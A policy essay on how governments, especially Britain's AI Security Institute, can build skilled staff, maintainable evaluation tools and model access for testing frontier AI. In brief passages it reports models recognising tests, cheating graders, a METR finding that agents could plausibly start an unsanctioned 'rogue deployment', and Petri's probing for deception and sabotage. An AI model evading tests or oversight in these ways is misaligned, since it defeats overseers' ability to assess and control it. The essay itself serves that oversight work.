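The shortage of skilled people is a strong reason to put the capacity in a single institution. Nguyen and colleagues call talent the scarcest resource, and three half-staffed testing teams would probably find less than one good team. Every additional testing body also gives spies another way to reach unreleased models, although a single body with access to every lab would be an attractive target. And when several bodies supervise the same work, nobody may be clearly responsible for it. Avahan's local programmes had this problem in 2009, when the state and the old lead partner both gave them instructions.

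One argument for splitting the work between institutions is that they can catch each other's errors. Under an American executive order from June 2026, the head of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for which models count as a cyber danger and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. Splitting the work also helps when a lab excludes one evaluator. When Anthropic reportedly kept AISI from testing Mythos 5.1, METR still tested it.

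Nguyen and colleagues would divide oversight by function and fund each part differently. Money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define a safe model, the labs would pay for shared testing software, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. The labs would have to commit money and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either one. This plan uses industry money better than Hassabis's does, because the labs would pay for the tools but not the standards. It requires several institutions to cooperate from the start, and some of them have never done this work.

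Skilled testers are scarce, so most of them should work in one public institute with a legal right to see models before release. Judgement is easier to divide among institutions. A separate regulator can decide how to respond to the institute's findings, and auditors can check whether the companies kept their promises. An outside evaluator, such as METR or a sponsored laboratory, can repeat a few of the institute's tests each year, under a right of access that doesn't depend on the companies' goodwill. Avahan's handover separated supervision from skill in much the same way.

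In the United States, the outside evaluator and the states matter more than they would elsewhere, because the president controls both the institute and any regulator. OpenAI wants federal law to override state rules on frontier risks, which would spare companies from meeting several versions of the same requirement. But if Congress did that and then underfunded the testing centre, the labs could release models after unfinished evaluations, and Illinois could no longer enforce its own audits.

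## Moving know-how and keeping the people who have it

Even with all of a lab's test software and manuals, a government institute might be unable to test a model properly. Part of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working alongside those who already have it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses a definition by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who studied how weapons designers learn their trade. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that hasn't been, and perhaps can't be, put into words, so documents alone can't pass it on.

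### A laser that nobody could copy from a journal

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary atmospheric pressure. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how seven British laboratories tried to build their own. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could make another in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there. Four of the 12 knowledge transfers Collins mapped involved a person moving for a long period.

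In a later interview, Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gave one reason the copies failed. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how long the wire between them can be. People who worked from the diagram naturally left a large, heavy capacitor on the bench, so the wire to the top electrode was too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laser knew to build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

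The experts often didn't know which details mattered either. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A British team tried to follow this advice and couldn't make them. Another British team filed them roughly to shape, an American team used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. So even a lab that tries to write down everything it knows about testing AI models will probably leave out things it has never noticed and insist on others that don't matter.

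The universities building lasers saw each other as competitors, and some of their scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. One admitted to telling "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Collins learned about this tactic only by pressing people on technical details, which suggests that a public institute needs some experts of its own before it can learn much from a lab. The most helpful British source was a government defence laboratory that was too far ahead of the universities to worry about competition from them. Frontier labs are also far ahead of public testers, but helping them is riskier because the testers might publish something damaging.

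Better documents can help. A later article on the laser included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. The American team that set out to follow it still telephoned the authors first, and changed the electrode material as a result.

Tacit knowledge can also disappear from an organisation that once had it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used historical records and designers' recollections to argue that knowledge of how to design nuclear weapons could be lost this way. They argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, a country that later wanted new weapons would partly have to reinvent them, even if it still had the old drawings.

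There is good evidence that a determined government can rebuild missing skill. In the Nth Country Experiment, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about bombs to design one from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts that they succeeded, although a design is much less than a working weapon. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of Mackenzie and Spinardi's argument, lists five countries that learned to make the bomb after the United States. But rebuilding skill takes time, which is a serious problem for an institute that has to test a new model every few months.

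### A cyber evaluation taken apart

Software is easier to copy than a laser because the same test script should run in much the same way anywhere, but a script is only part of an evaluation. One example is AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5, in which the model took over a simulated network in six of ten attempts. The table divides a test of this kind into what a new evaluator could read in a manual and what they would probably have to learn on the job. The division is a judgement based largely on problems that AISI and Anthropic have disclosed.

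| Part of the test | What a manual can cover | What evaluators learn by doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Building the network | The machines, their software and their planted weaknesses | Spotting a way out of the test that nobody intended |
| Setting up the model | The prompts, the tools and which version to use | Telling a model that can't do a step from one that refused or gave up |
| Setting the budget | The cap on computing power and the number of attempts | Judging whether a stalled run would succeed with more |
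| Reading the logs | What counts as a completed step | Noticing a broken tool, or a model that has recognised the test |
| Reporting the result | The success rate and its margin of error | Deciding how far to trust it |

The last row shows the difference most clearly. When a model succeeds in six of ten attempts, a standard formula puts its true success rate between about 31% and 83%. Anyone can learn that formula from a textbook, but a tester can't use it to work out whether the four failures came from the model's limits or from a poor set-up.

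An inexperienced tester is also less likely to discover a mistake. Unlike a badly built laser, which obviously doesn't work, a badly run evaluation still produces a score. That score is usually low, which looks just like evidence that the model is safe.

Some of the know-how in the right-hand column is eventually written into the manual. For example, anyone can now follow AISI's advice, reported by MLex, to consider the computing budget behind a cyber result, but somebody had to notice the problem first. Each new generation of models brings problems that nobody has written down yet, so an institute needs people who can notice them.

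### How AISI built its team

AISI is the fullest example of a government building this kind of skill from almost nothing. Its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (November 2023), mentioned a new British supercomputer built for AI. That was useful to offer researchers, who can do little without powerful machines.

The institute hired its first leaders from both the labs and the security services. In mid-2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page, its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. When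 the government renamed the institute in February 2025, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told MPs that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Few people know both AI and any of those subjects well, so a mixture of backgrounds suits the institute's work.

AISI's technical staff roughly tripled in the two years from May 2024. In describing itself, AISI advertises a startup atmosphere, access to unreleased models and priority on public computers, but not its salaries. These attractions probably matter a good deal to people who could earn more at a lab, but access to the models depends on labs continuing to provide them voluntarily.

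In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for AISI, nearly twice its existing annual budget. If the money were spread over three years, it would raise the annual budget by about 60%.

The team has produced findings that no lab gave it. For one of the more useful ones, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which only their developers can run. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute has also published experiments in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people.

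New evaluators can also practice on open models, because an institute can examine their internals without asking a lab for permission or agreeing with the lab on what it may publish. They would still need some time with the newest closed models, which may behave differently.

By late 2026 AISI was confident enough to give ministers unwelcome advice. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read part of the letter to MPs the next day, including the institute's admission that it remained "highly uncertain" (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

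### Who has left

Outsiders can't calculate AISI's staff turnover from its published headcount, which doesn't show how many people have left. Leadership changes are easier to track, and they came quickly. Three of the four leaders named above had left those jobs by mid-October 2026.

Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September because of personal circumstances. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she would continue to advise on AI safety and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Two weeks later, the witness list for *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), a hearing of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, described Irving as co-founder and chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution. It also named Henry de Zoete as AISI's director, the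 post Beaumont had held on an interim basis.

Leung and Irving were AISI's two most senior technical figures with a background at OpenAI. How much of their knowledge AISI keeps depends on how much they had already taught the staff below them. As vice-chair, Leung can still give advice, but she is unlikely to review test logs with a new recruit. Neither of them went to one of the large labs, and three departures are too few to show that AISI has a general problem keeping staff.

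In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that AISI's work had relied on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and that the government must protect and strengthen both.

Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic in 2026 is the best-documented one from British public life to a lab, though he came from outside AISI. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior role at the company while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds advanced research. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to the AI minister, called this a clear conflict of interest. It asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by having the person step aside from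 certain decisions.

### What each way of moving skill costs

The pay gap can be large in the United States. The top salary for most federal employees is $195,200, or $250,600 with every permitted award and bonus, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's AI policies. The median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000. The federal personnel office can allow higher pay for posts it considers critical, and Mahmood wants it to do so for some AI jobs.

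Conflict-of-interest rules add to the cost of moving, because people who leave the industry for the US government usually have to sell most of their shares in private technology companies. The rule makes sense for a testing body, since an evaluator who owns shares in a lab gains when the lab's model does well. But it is hardest on long-serving employees, who are likely to hold the most shares and to know the most about how their lab tests its models.

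Hiring is one of several ways to move skill, and the table compares the main ones. The United States already requires selling shares, but most of the other safeguards in the last column are suggestions.

| Method | Main cost | Conflict of interest | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent hiring from labs | High salaries | Shares, old friendships and hopes of going back | Sell the shares, and have no final say on the former employer's models for a fixed period |
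| Lab staff on loan to the government | Little money if the lab keeps paying them | The lab employs its own examiner | Keep them away from all frontier models under test and from secret tests |
| Government staff on loan to a lab | The institute loses a tester for months | They may want a job there | The government pays them, and they can't join the lab for a fixed period |
| Joint research | Staff time | The institute may later judge its own work | Use different people for the assessment |
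| Fellowships | Training that soon leaves | Fellows may be applying to the labs they test | Declare applications and step aside from those labs' models |
| Training by former lab staff | Time of the best evaluators | Trainees may adopt one lab's blind spots | Use trainers from several labs |

Permanent hiring moves the most skill and keeps it longest, but it is hard to decide what a recruit from a lab can work on. If someone from Anthropic has to avoid Anthropic's models for two years, the institute loses their help on the models they know best. Letting them test only other companies' models doesn't fully solve the problem, because those companies are their former employer's rivals. It seems better to let recruits explain methods and write tests straight away, and have somebody else sign the findings.

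Borrowing staff from labs costs less but is harder to make safe. The main American scheme for borrowing outside staff, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, covers universities, non-profits and government-sponsored research centres but not companies. The Pentagon has a separate exchange with private firms. Mahmood proposes extending that exchange to AI jobs across the government and creating a reserve of technical experts who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. The reserve might work well for helping the Pentagon adopt AI, but it would be a bad way to staff a testing institute, because a reservist could examine a model and be back at its developer, or a competitor, within months.

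Sending government staff to the labs looks more promising. At the session where Burnham read AISI's letter, the prime minister proposed that independent experts check how developers manage risks, and that they might be embedded inside the labs. In Collins's study, hosts sometimes showed visitors only part of their equipment, which is a reason to prefer long stays to visits. Someone who spends six months with a testing team will also see the failed runs and the arguments about what went wrong. Shorter stays can produce results too, as the METR researcher who found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring had spent only weeks there. The risk is that the lab will hire the staff member after the public has paid for the training.

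Joint research is easier to arrange, and AISI does a lot of it, including under a research agreement with Google DeepMind. AISI says its close work with companies lets it support their decisions about safety. That probably makes the models safer, but it could make AISI a less independent judge of them, because an evaluator who suggested a safeguard may be reluctant to report later that it doesn't work.

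A lab can also create a conflict of interest for a whole institution without employing anyone in it. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, is to receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and the Biosecurity Lab's job is to detect biological threats, not judge AI models. Such a gift would be much more troubling for a testing institute, because the companies it examines would provide up to two thirds of its resources.

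When former lab staff train others, they have less time for their own work, and a budget is likely to overlook this loss. One of the laser's inventors travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement to give talks and attend conferences, and reported that development stopped for the whole year. In Britain, the defence laboratory that had helped everyone became less accessible because it received too many enquiries. An institute with only two or three experts could easily overload them in the same way, so it should reduce their testing duties when they teach.

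### How many people a testing unit has to hire

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe AISI. Suppose a unit needs 60 trained evaluators and each recruit takes nine months to train. If a quarter of the evaluators leave each year, the unit has to hire 15 replacements a year and will have about 11 people in training at any time. If 40% leave, it has to hire 24 a year and will have 18 in training.

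The same arithmetic applies to fellows who all leave after a fixed term. A fellow on a two-year term has only 15 months left for useful work after training.

| Staffing pattern | Hires per year | Trainees at any time | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter leave each year | 15 | 11 | 71 |
| 40% leave each year | 24 | 18 | 78 |
| Everyone is on a two-year fellowship | 48 | 36 | 96 |
| Everyone is on a one-year fellowship | 240 | 180 | 240 |

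Governments like short terms, though nobody would staff a unit with one-year fellows alone. The US Tech Force, which the federal personnel office announced in December 2025, places groups of 1,000 technical fellows in agencies for one or two years. It attracted more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, so short terms appeal to applicants too. They suit people who are already trained, such as an engineer from a lab's testing team. For beginners, they make sense mainly as a trial period before a permanent job.

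The example also gives a rough idea of what it is worth paying to keep people. Lowering turnover from 40% to 25% would save nearly seven trainee posts. If trainees cost as much as trained staff, that would free enough money to pay everyone about 9% more. The unit would also gain a little from its experts spending less time on training. But a 9% rise is small compared with a lab salary more than twice the federal maximum, so a government that wants to compete on pay will need extra money. It could also make the work more attractive, for instance by letting researchers publish.

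These numbers hold only if every trainee finishes, which is optimistic. If one in five dropped out at the end of training, the unit with 25% turnover would have to hire about 19 people a year instead of 15.

Hiring also has to continue when budgets are tight. Suppose the unit with 25% turnover stops recruiting for a year. For the first nine months, people already in training replace those who leave. The number of trained evaluators stays at 60, so a minister who looked only at that number would see no harm from the freeze. After that, nobody is left in training, and recruits hired when the freeze ends need nine months to train. The number of evaluators therefore falls until nine months after the freeze ends, when it reaches about 45. With 40% turnover, it would fall to 36.

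## Handing over evaluation software and tests that the recipient can maintain

A lab can give a public institute its test software in an afternoon, because copying it is easy. Keeping the software useful takes much more work. It breaks when the programs it depends on change, and the tests reveal less once models become too capable for them or learn to recognise them.

### The layers of a toolkit

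In a hacking evaluation, one program sends the model its instructions, runs the commands it chooses and logs everything. The model works on a task, such as breaking into a simulated network, inside a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment. A grader, which can be a short script, a person or another AI model, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. Evaluators also keep some test items secret and store earlier models' results.

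A recipient can copy most of this, but some layers age much faster than others. The times in the table are rough judgements.

| Layer | Can the recipient copy it? | What makes it go out of date | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that runs the tests | Yes, if the licence allows it | Changes in models and other software | Months, without repairs |
| Tasks | Yes | Models master or recognise them | Months to a couple of years |
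| Secret items | Yes, but every copy can leak | A leak, or a model training on them | As soon as they leak |
| Grader | Its instructions, but not a closed grading model | The developer changes or withdraws the model | Whenever the developer decides |
| Sandbox | The design, but not the machines | New software, and models that find a way out | Months |
| Past results | Yes | Any change in how the test runs | At the next major change |

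Evaluators can compare a past score with a new one only if they can recreate the original set-up, including the hardware, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.7. A recipient therefore needs the settings and full logs as well as the scores.

Secret test questions are also hard to protect. To test a closed model, evaluators normally send their questions to its developer's computers, so they have to trust the developer not to keep the questions or train on them.

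### Inspect, a tool that a government wrote

The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect shows that a public body can build test software that others want. According to the *Inspect* website, the framework has standard parts for writing prompts, giving a model tools, holding long conversations and using another model as the grader. Other people can write add-ons without changing the core. The institute lists several sandboxes of its own, another by the evaluation non-profit Meridian Labs, and tools for analysing transcripts by Meridian and a group called Transluce.

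Inspect has an MIT licence, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Inspect*, so anyone can use, change and share the code if they keep the copyright notice. On the funding site Manifund, one outside developer with a small grant reported 28 accepted changes to Inspect and 25 to its library of tests over seven months. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* argues that the benefits grow as more evaluators share one framework, partly because they can then exchange tests easily.

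The library, Inspect Evals, is a separate project with its own maintainers. By September 2025 it held more than 90 evaluations, and its users included AISI, METR and the American testing centre, which based its version of Cybench, a hacking test, on the library's code.

Paying for repairs was harder than finding users. In 2025 Arcadia Impact, which then ran the library under contract to AISI, asked to expand from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to three, but budget limits and a new tax charge reduced the team to 1.2, or roughly one person for every 75 tests. Private donors then promised $50,000 to help the project through the autumn. Including their money, three months of work would cost about £90,000. At that rate, a year would cost £360,000, roughly half a percent of AISI's annual budget at the time, so the shortage probably had more to do with priorities than with what AISI could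 afford.

The library's users had good reason to want a larger team. Staff at AISI and the American centre reported problems to Arcadia, and some users were checking tests themselves before trusting them. Some tests crashed, and others had badly configured tools or gave credit to models that had cheated. A new version of software from Hugging Face stopped some evaluations from running. Arcadia warned that such changes can also alter how a test behaves without anyone noticing.

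The library has since changed maintainers. The September 2026 release page, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), lists the maintainer as Generality Labs, a London non-profit. Generality Labs now accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance, and asks everyone else to report faults and upload their logs. This may well improve quality, but a government without approval must either maintain its own copy or wait for someone else to repair a broken test.

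### Petri, a tool that a lab gave away

Petri is the clearest case of a lab-built safety tool passing to an outside maintainer. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 to look for problems such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes how an "auditor" model reads a short scenario, plays the user and simulates any tools the scenario needs. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach if the model under test resists. A "judge" model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 qualities, including whether the model realised it was being tested.

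The tool soon needed major work. After three months, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new ways to stop models from noticing that they were being tested. Version 3, released in May 2026, came with an add-on that makes tests more realistic by using a model's real instructions and surrounding software. Petri's auditor could write the beginning of the tested model's reply, but Meridian has turned this off by default because many leading models no longer allow it.

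Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic handed development to Meridian at the same time. Anthropic said it wanted Petri to be independent of any lab so that people would see its results as neutral. It compared the move to its donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, to the Linux Foundation. It did not mention any money for upkeep. SourceForge lists an MIT licence for Petri, so others could continue developing the existing code if Anthropic or Meridian lost interest.

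Meridian now develops Petri with AISI's Red Team, which is probably the best feature of the arrangement. AISI had already made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, so some of the tool's main users now help write it. Petri also works with Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which examines one behaviour in depth.

Petri still needs AI models to run, and those usually belong to labs. Meridian's example commands use Claude models as both auditor and judge. Users can choose other models, but Meridian warns that companies may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests, and Petri makes such requests by design. An institute could avoid this by running open-weight models on its own machines, after checking that they audit and judge as well as closed models.

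It is too early to say whether Meridian Labs can manage another overhaul of Petri without Anthropic. Version 3 was released with the handover, and Anthropic presented the update as its own. Meridian has since published smaller releases, with changes such as a better transcript viewer.

Many of these tools may also depend on the same few people. *JJ Allaire*, a developer's profile on the Python software distribution site PyPI, lists Inspect, Inspect Evals, Meridian's Scout and add-ons for Petri. An institute that relies on all of them should find out who else, if anyone, can publish new versions.

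### DualChem and its single partner

*DualChem* is a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built in partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts chose the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are realistic, and their answers could help someone make either a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas many earlier benchmarks used requests for help that was obviously harmful.

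Scale tested about 30 leading models with it. They typically answered around half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

Scale keeps DualChem's questions out of public datasets because models learn widely distributed tests. The top score is 67%, so the benchmark has some room before it becomes too easy. Replacing it could be slow, since it appeared 20 months after Scale and the government announced their partnership in February 2025. Some of that time presumably went on setting up the partnership, so a second benchmark might be quicker.

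CAISSI could probably keep running DualChem without Scale if it holds the questions and the grading guide, but FedScoop does not report who owns them. Writing new questions would be harder because CAISSI would need its own chemists, reviewers who can judge how dangerous an answer is, and a way to check the reviewers' judgements against each other. The government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed knowledge of the risks, so it would have some expertise to draw on. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could "build this over and over again" in any field the government cares about, but getting more tests from Scale wouldn't make CAISSI better at writing its own.

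Scale AI also builds testing systems for private companies. When the partnership began, it said model developers would be able to use the jointly developed methods through Scale. This could spread good tests, but it gives the company a commercial interest in the developers whose models those tests evaluate.

### NIST's unreleased data

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, runs its AI Technology Evaluation differently. Outside organisations supply a task and a dataset that nobody else can get. Companies and universities volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores. In its road map, NIST (2026) says it eventually wants hundreds of tests. The programme launched that summer with three tests and results from one model.

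The three cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, so none is a safety test. NIST's *FAQs* warn that a model's results on these tasks may not carry over to new ones. The programme matters here mainly because a public agency keeps the data, the scoring software and the results. The agency protects both the data and the models as controlled government information.

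If a data provider left, NIST could therefore keep running that provider's test. But it would need a new dataset once models had mastered the old one, and a general testing division is unlikely to have specialists in every subject. Still, losing one of many providers would leave a gap in one subject, while losing Scale could stop all work on new DualChem questions. NIST's arrangement seems safer to copy for AI safety, though NIST hasn't yet shown that enough outsiders will contribute data.

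### The Afghan Air Force

The United States spent more than $8.5 billion on Afghanistan's air forces from 2010 onwards. *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), an audit by SIGAR, the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, examined whether they could keep operating without American help. The Pentagon received a classified version in January 2021, seven months before the Afghan government fell. By then the Afghans could do almost all the maintenance on one type of aircraft, but foreign contractors did most of it on the other six.

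| Aircraft | Share of maintenance done by Afghans, March 2020 |
|---|---|
| Mi-17 helicopter | 95% |
| C-208 and AC-208 planes | 40% |
| C-130 and A-29 planes, MD-530 helicopter | 30% or less |
| UH-60 Black Hawk helicopter | None |

Afghan mechanics already knew the Russian-designed Mi-17 helicopter. Defense One (2022) reports that the Afghan force came to depend even more on contractors after American lawmakers pushed the Pentagon to supply Black Hawks. Commanders of Afghanistan's special operations air wing expected their Mi-17 mechanics to need about six years to switch to the Black Hawk.

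The staffing figures looked far better than this. In May 2020 the air force had filled 745 of its 770 maintenance posts. A few months earlier it had assigned 152 people to Black Hawk maintenance, although contractors did all the work. The basic course that mechanics took abroad had also shrunk from about 900 hours to 600. Students were supposed to complete the rest at a centre in Kabul, but it opened late and then the pandemic delayed its training.

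In February 2020 the United States agreed, in a deal with the Taliban, to withdraw its contractors along with its troops. SIGAR recommended a plan to keep essential maintenance going if the contractors left, and the American and NATO commands agreed with the recommendation.

On-site contractors began leaving in May 2021. In June the share of Black Hawks ready to fly fell from 77% to 39%, and the share of AC-208s from 93% to 63%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog*. Former Afghan general Sami Sadat said in the magazine's *US Set Up Afghans for Failure* that neither government had a plan to get the grounded Black Hawks flying again.

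The contractors' departure was only part of the cause. Crews were also flying the remaining aircraft harder during a Taliban offensive. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) explains that the whole Afghan military collapsed in August for many other reasons too, including the loss of morale and of American airstrikes. But few people could have expected the air force to cope alone in 2021, since it was not projected to be self-sufficient until 2030 at the earliest. The highest rating American assessors recorded for Afghan forces during the handover of security was "independent with advisors".

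The Pentagon paid for the Afghans' contractors, so a decision in Washington could remove them all at once. That dependence was the mistake, not the use of contractors, which the American military also relies on heavily. A testing institute can safely pay Meridian or Generality Labs to maintain its tools, but it would be as vulnerable as the Afghans were if a lab paid for that maintenance.

Judging by the Black Hawk example, an institute should also sometimes turn down the more advanced tool, because a simple test that its own staff can repair may be more useful than a sophisticated one that only the lab's engineers understand.

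### Checks before accepting a tool

An institute should make five checks while the donor is still available to fix whatever they reveal.

- The licence lets the institute use, change and share the tool permanently. It should cover the questions, grading instructions and past results as well as the code. In a partnership like the one behind DualChem, the two sides should settle this before anyone writes a question.
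- Someone who has never used the tool can install it and reproduce an old result from the documentation alone. Every call to the donor for help marks a gap to fill.
- At least two people outside the donor can repair the tool and publish a new version. The institute should employ one of them and pay the other itself.
- The budget includes money for repairs and new tasks every year. Arcadia's figures suggest about three people for a library of 90 tests, mostly for repairs and improvements. New tasks in fields such as chemistry also need specialists, so they cost extra.
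- The institute has made one major change without the donor's help. For a tool like Petri, it could replace the judge with a model from another developer, score a few hundred old transcripts again and explain the largest differences. Staff who can do this understand the software, the grader and the old results well enough to keep the tool going. If they can't, the institute should treat the tool as borrowed and keep an older test that it can maintain.

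## Securing access to models and company information

An institute with skilled staff and tools it can repair still depends on a lab for models to test. Its access might be an account that any customer could open or a desk in the lab's office, and the type of access largely determines what the institute can find out.

### What each kind of access is good for

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, but its safeguards limit what they learn. If the model refuses to help with an attack, the tester knows that the safeguards worked but not whether the model was capable of helping. Testing a version without the safeguards can answer that.

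Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and labs often show customers only a summary of it. The full text can help a tester work out whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it, gave up, or realised it was being tested.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. An evaluator who has them can study the model's internals, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, and keep test questions secret by running them on machines the lab can't see. Labs guard their weights closely because anyone who copies them has the model. A lab can offer a partial substitute by letting the evaluator retrain the model on the lab's servers.

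| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's risk documents | Whether its argument holds together | Facts the lab left out |
| Public interface | What ordinary users can do with the model | Abilities behind the filters |
| Version without safeguards | What someone who beat the filters could do | Why the model failed at a task |
| Visible reasoning | Why it failed, and sometimes whether it recognised the test | Reasoning it doesn't write down |
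| Model weights | How it works inside, and what retraining brings out | How the lab trained it and uses it |
| Training records | How fast models are improving, and whether training taught them to pass the tests | What staff know but never recorded |
| Staff interviews | Which numbers the staff distrust, and what they plan next | Whatever nobody mentions |

METR has worked at several of these levels. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. The reviewers could judge the report's reasoning but could not independently check its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

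For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models, with access to the models' full reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. Nobody could have judged that from a public interface, because it depended on the companies' internal security as well as on the models.

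### Voluntary testing in the United States

Most access to unreleased models is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the Commerce Department's centre test their models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in 2026. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the companies provide versions with few or no guardrails. The testers come from several agencies, including the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, so the group probably includes people who understand weapons.

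The government did not disclose the details of these agreements, so outsiders can't tell how much time the testers get or whether they may publish results a company dislikes.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a separate process for models that are good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. A lab can ask whether a model it is developing is a "covered frontier model", one that passes a classified threshold. If it is, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the lab and the government choose together.

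*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agencies met the deadline. But the 30 days are a maximum, so a lab that offered three would still comply with the order. The framework doesn't cover biological weapons or automated AI research. The order also prohibits using this part of it to create a compulsory licence, and requires the government to accept suitable confidentiality terms. Because the order doesn't publicly define a covered model, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, outsiders can't tell whether a lab that didn't take part should have.

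The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but thinks it builds significant institutions. That counts in the order's favour, since Congress could later make an existing process compulsory more easily than it could create one. For now, even the companies taking part find the process hard to follow. In July, *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported that technology companies and policy groups were worried about the government's secrecy, and that its civilian and intelligence agencies seemed poorly coordinated.

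### Who kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI

On 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) recounts that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 in September without giving AISI early access, which at the time looked like the company's decision.

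A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models, and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But in June, AISI tested early snapshots of Mythos 5 before its release, which is hard to reconcile with that policy unless American testers had already finished with them. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, but it had said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to widen access to international partners.

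The administration soon reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. Neither the companies nor the president's representatives immediately responded to Reuters. The system card for Mythos 5.2, which includes AISI's testing, suggests that the Telegraph was right.

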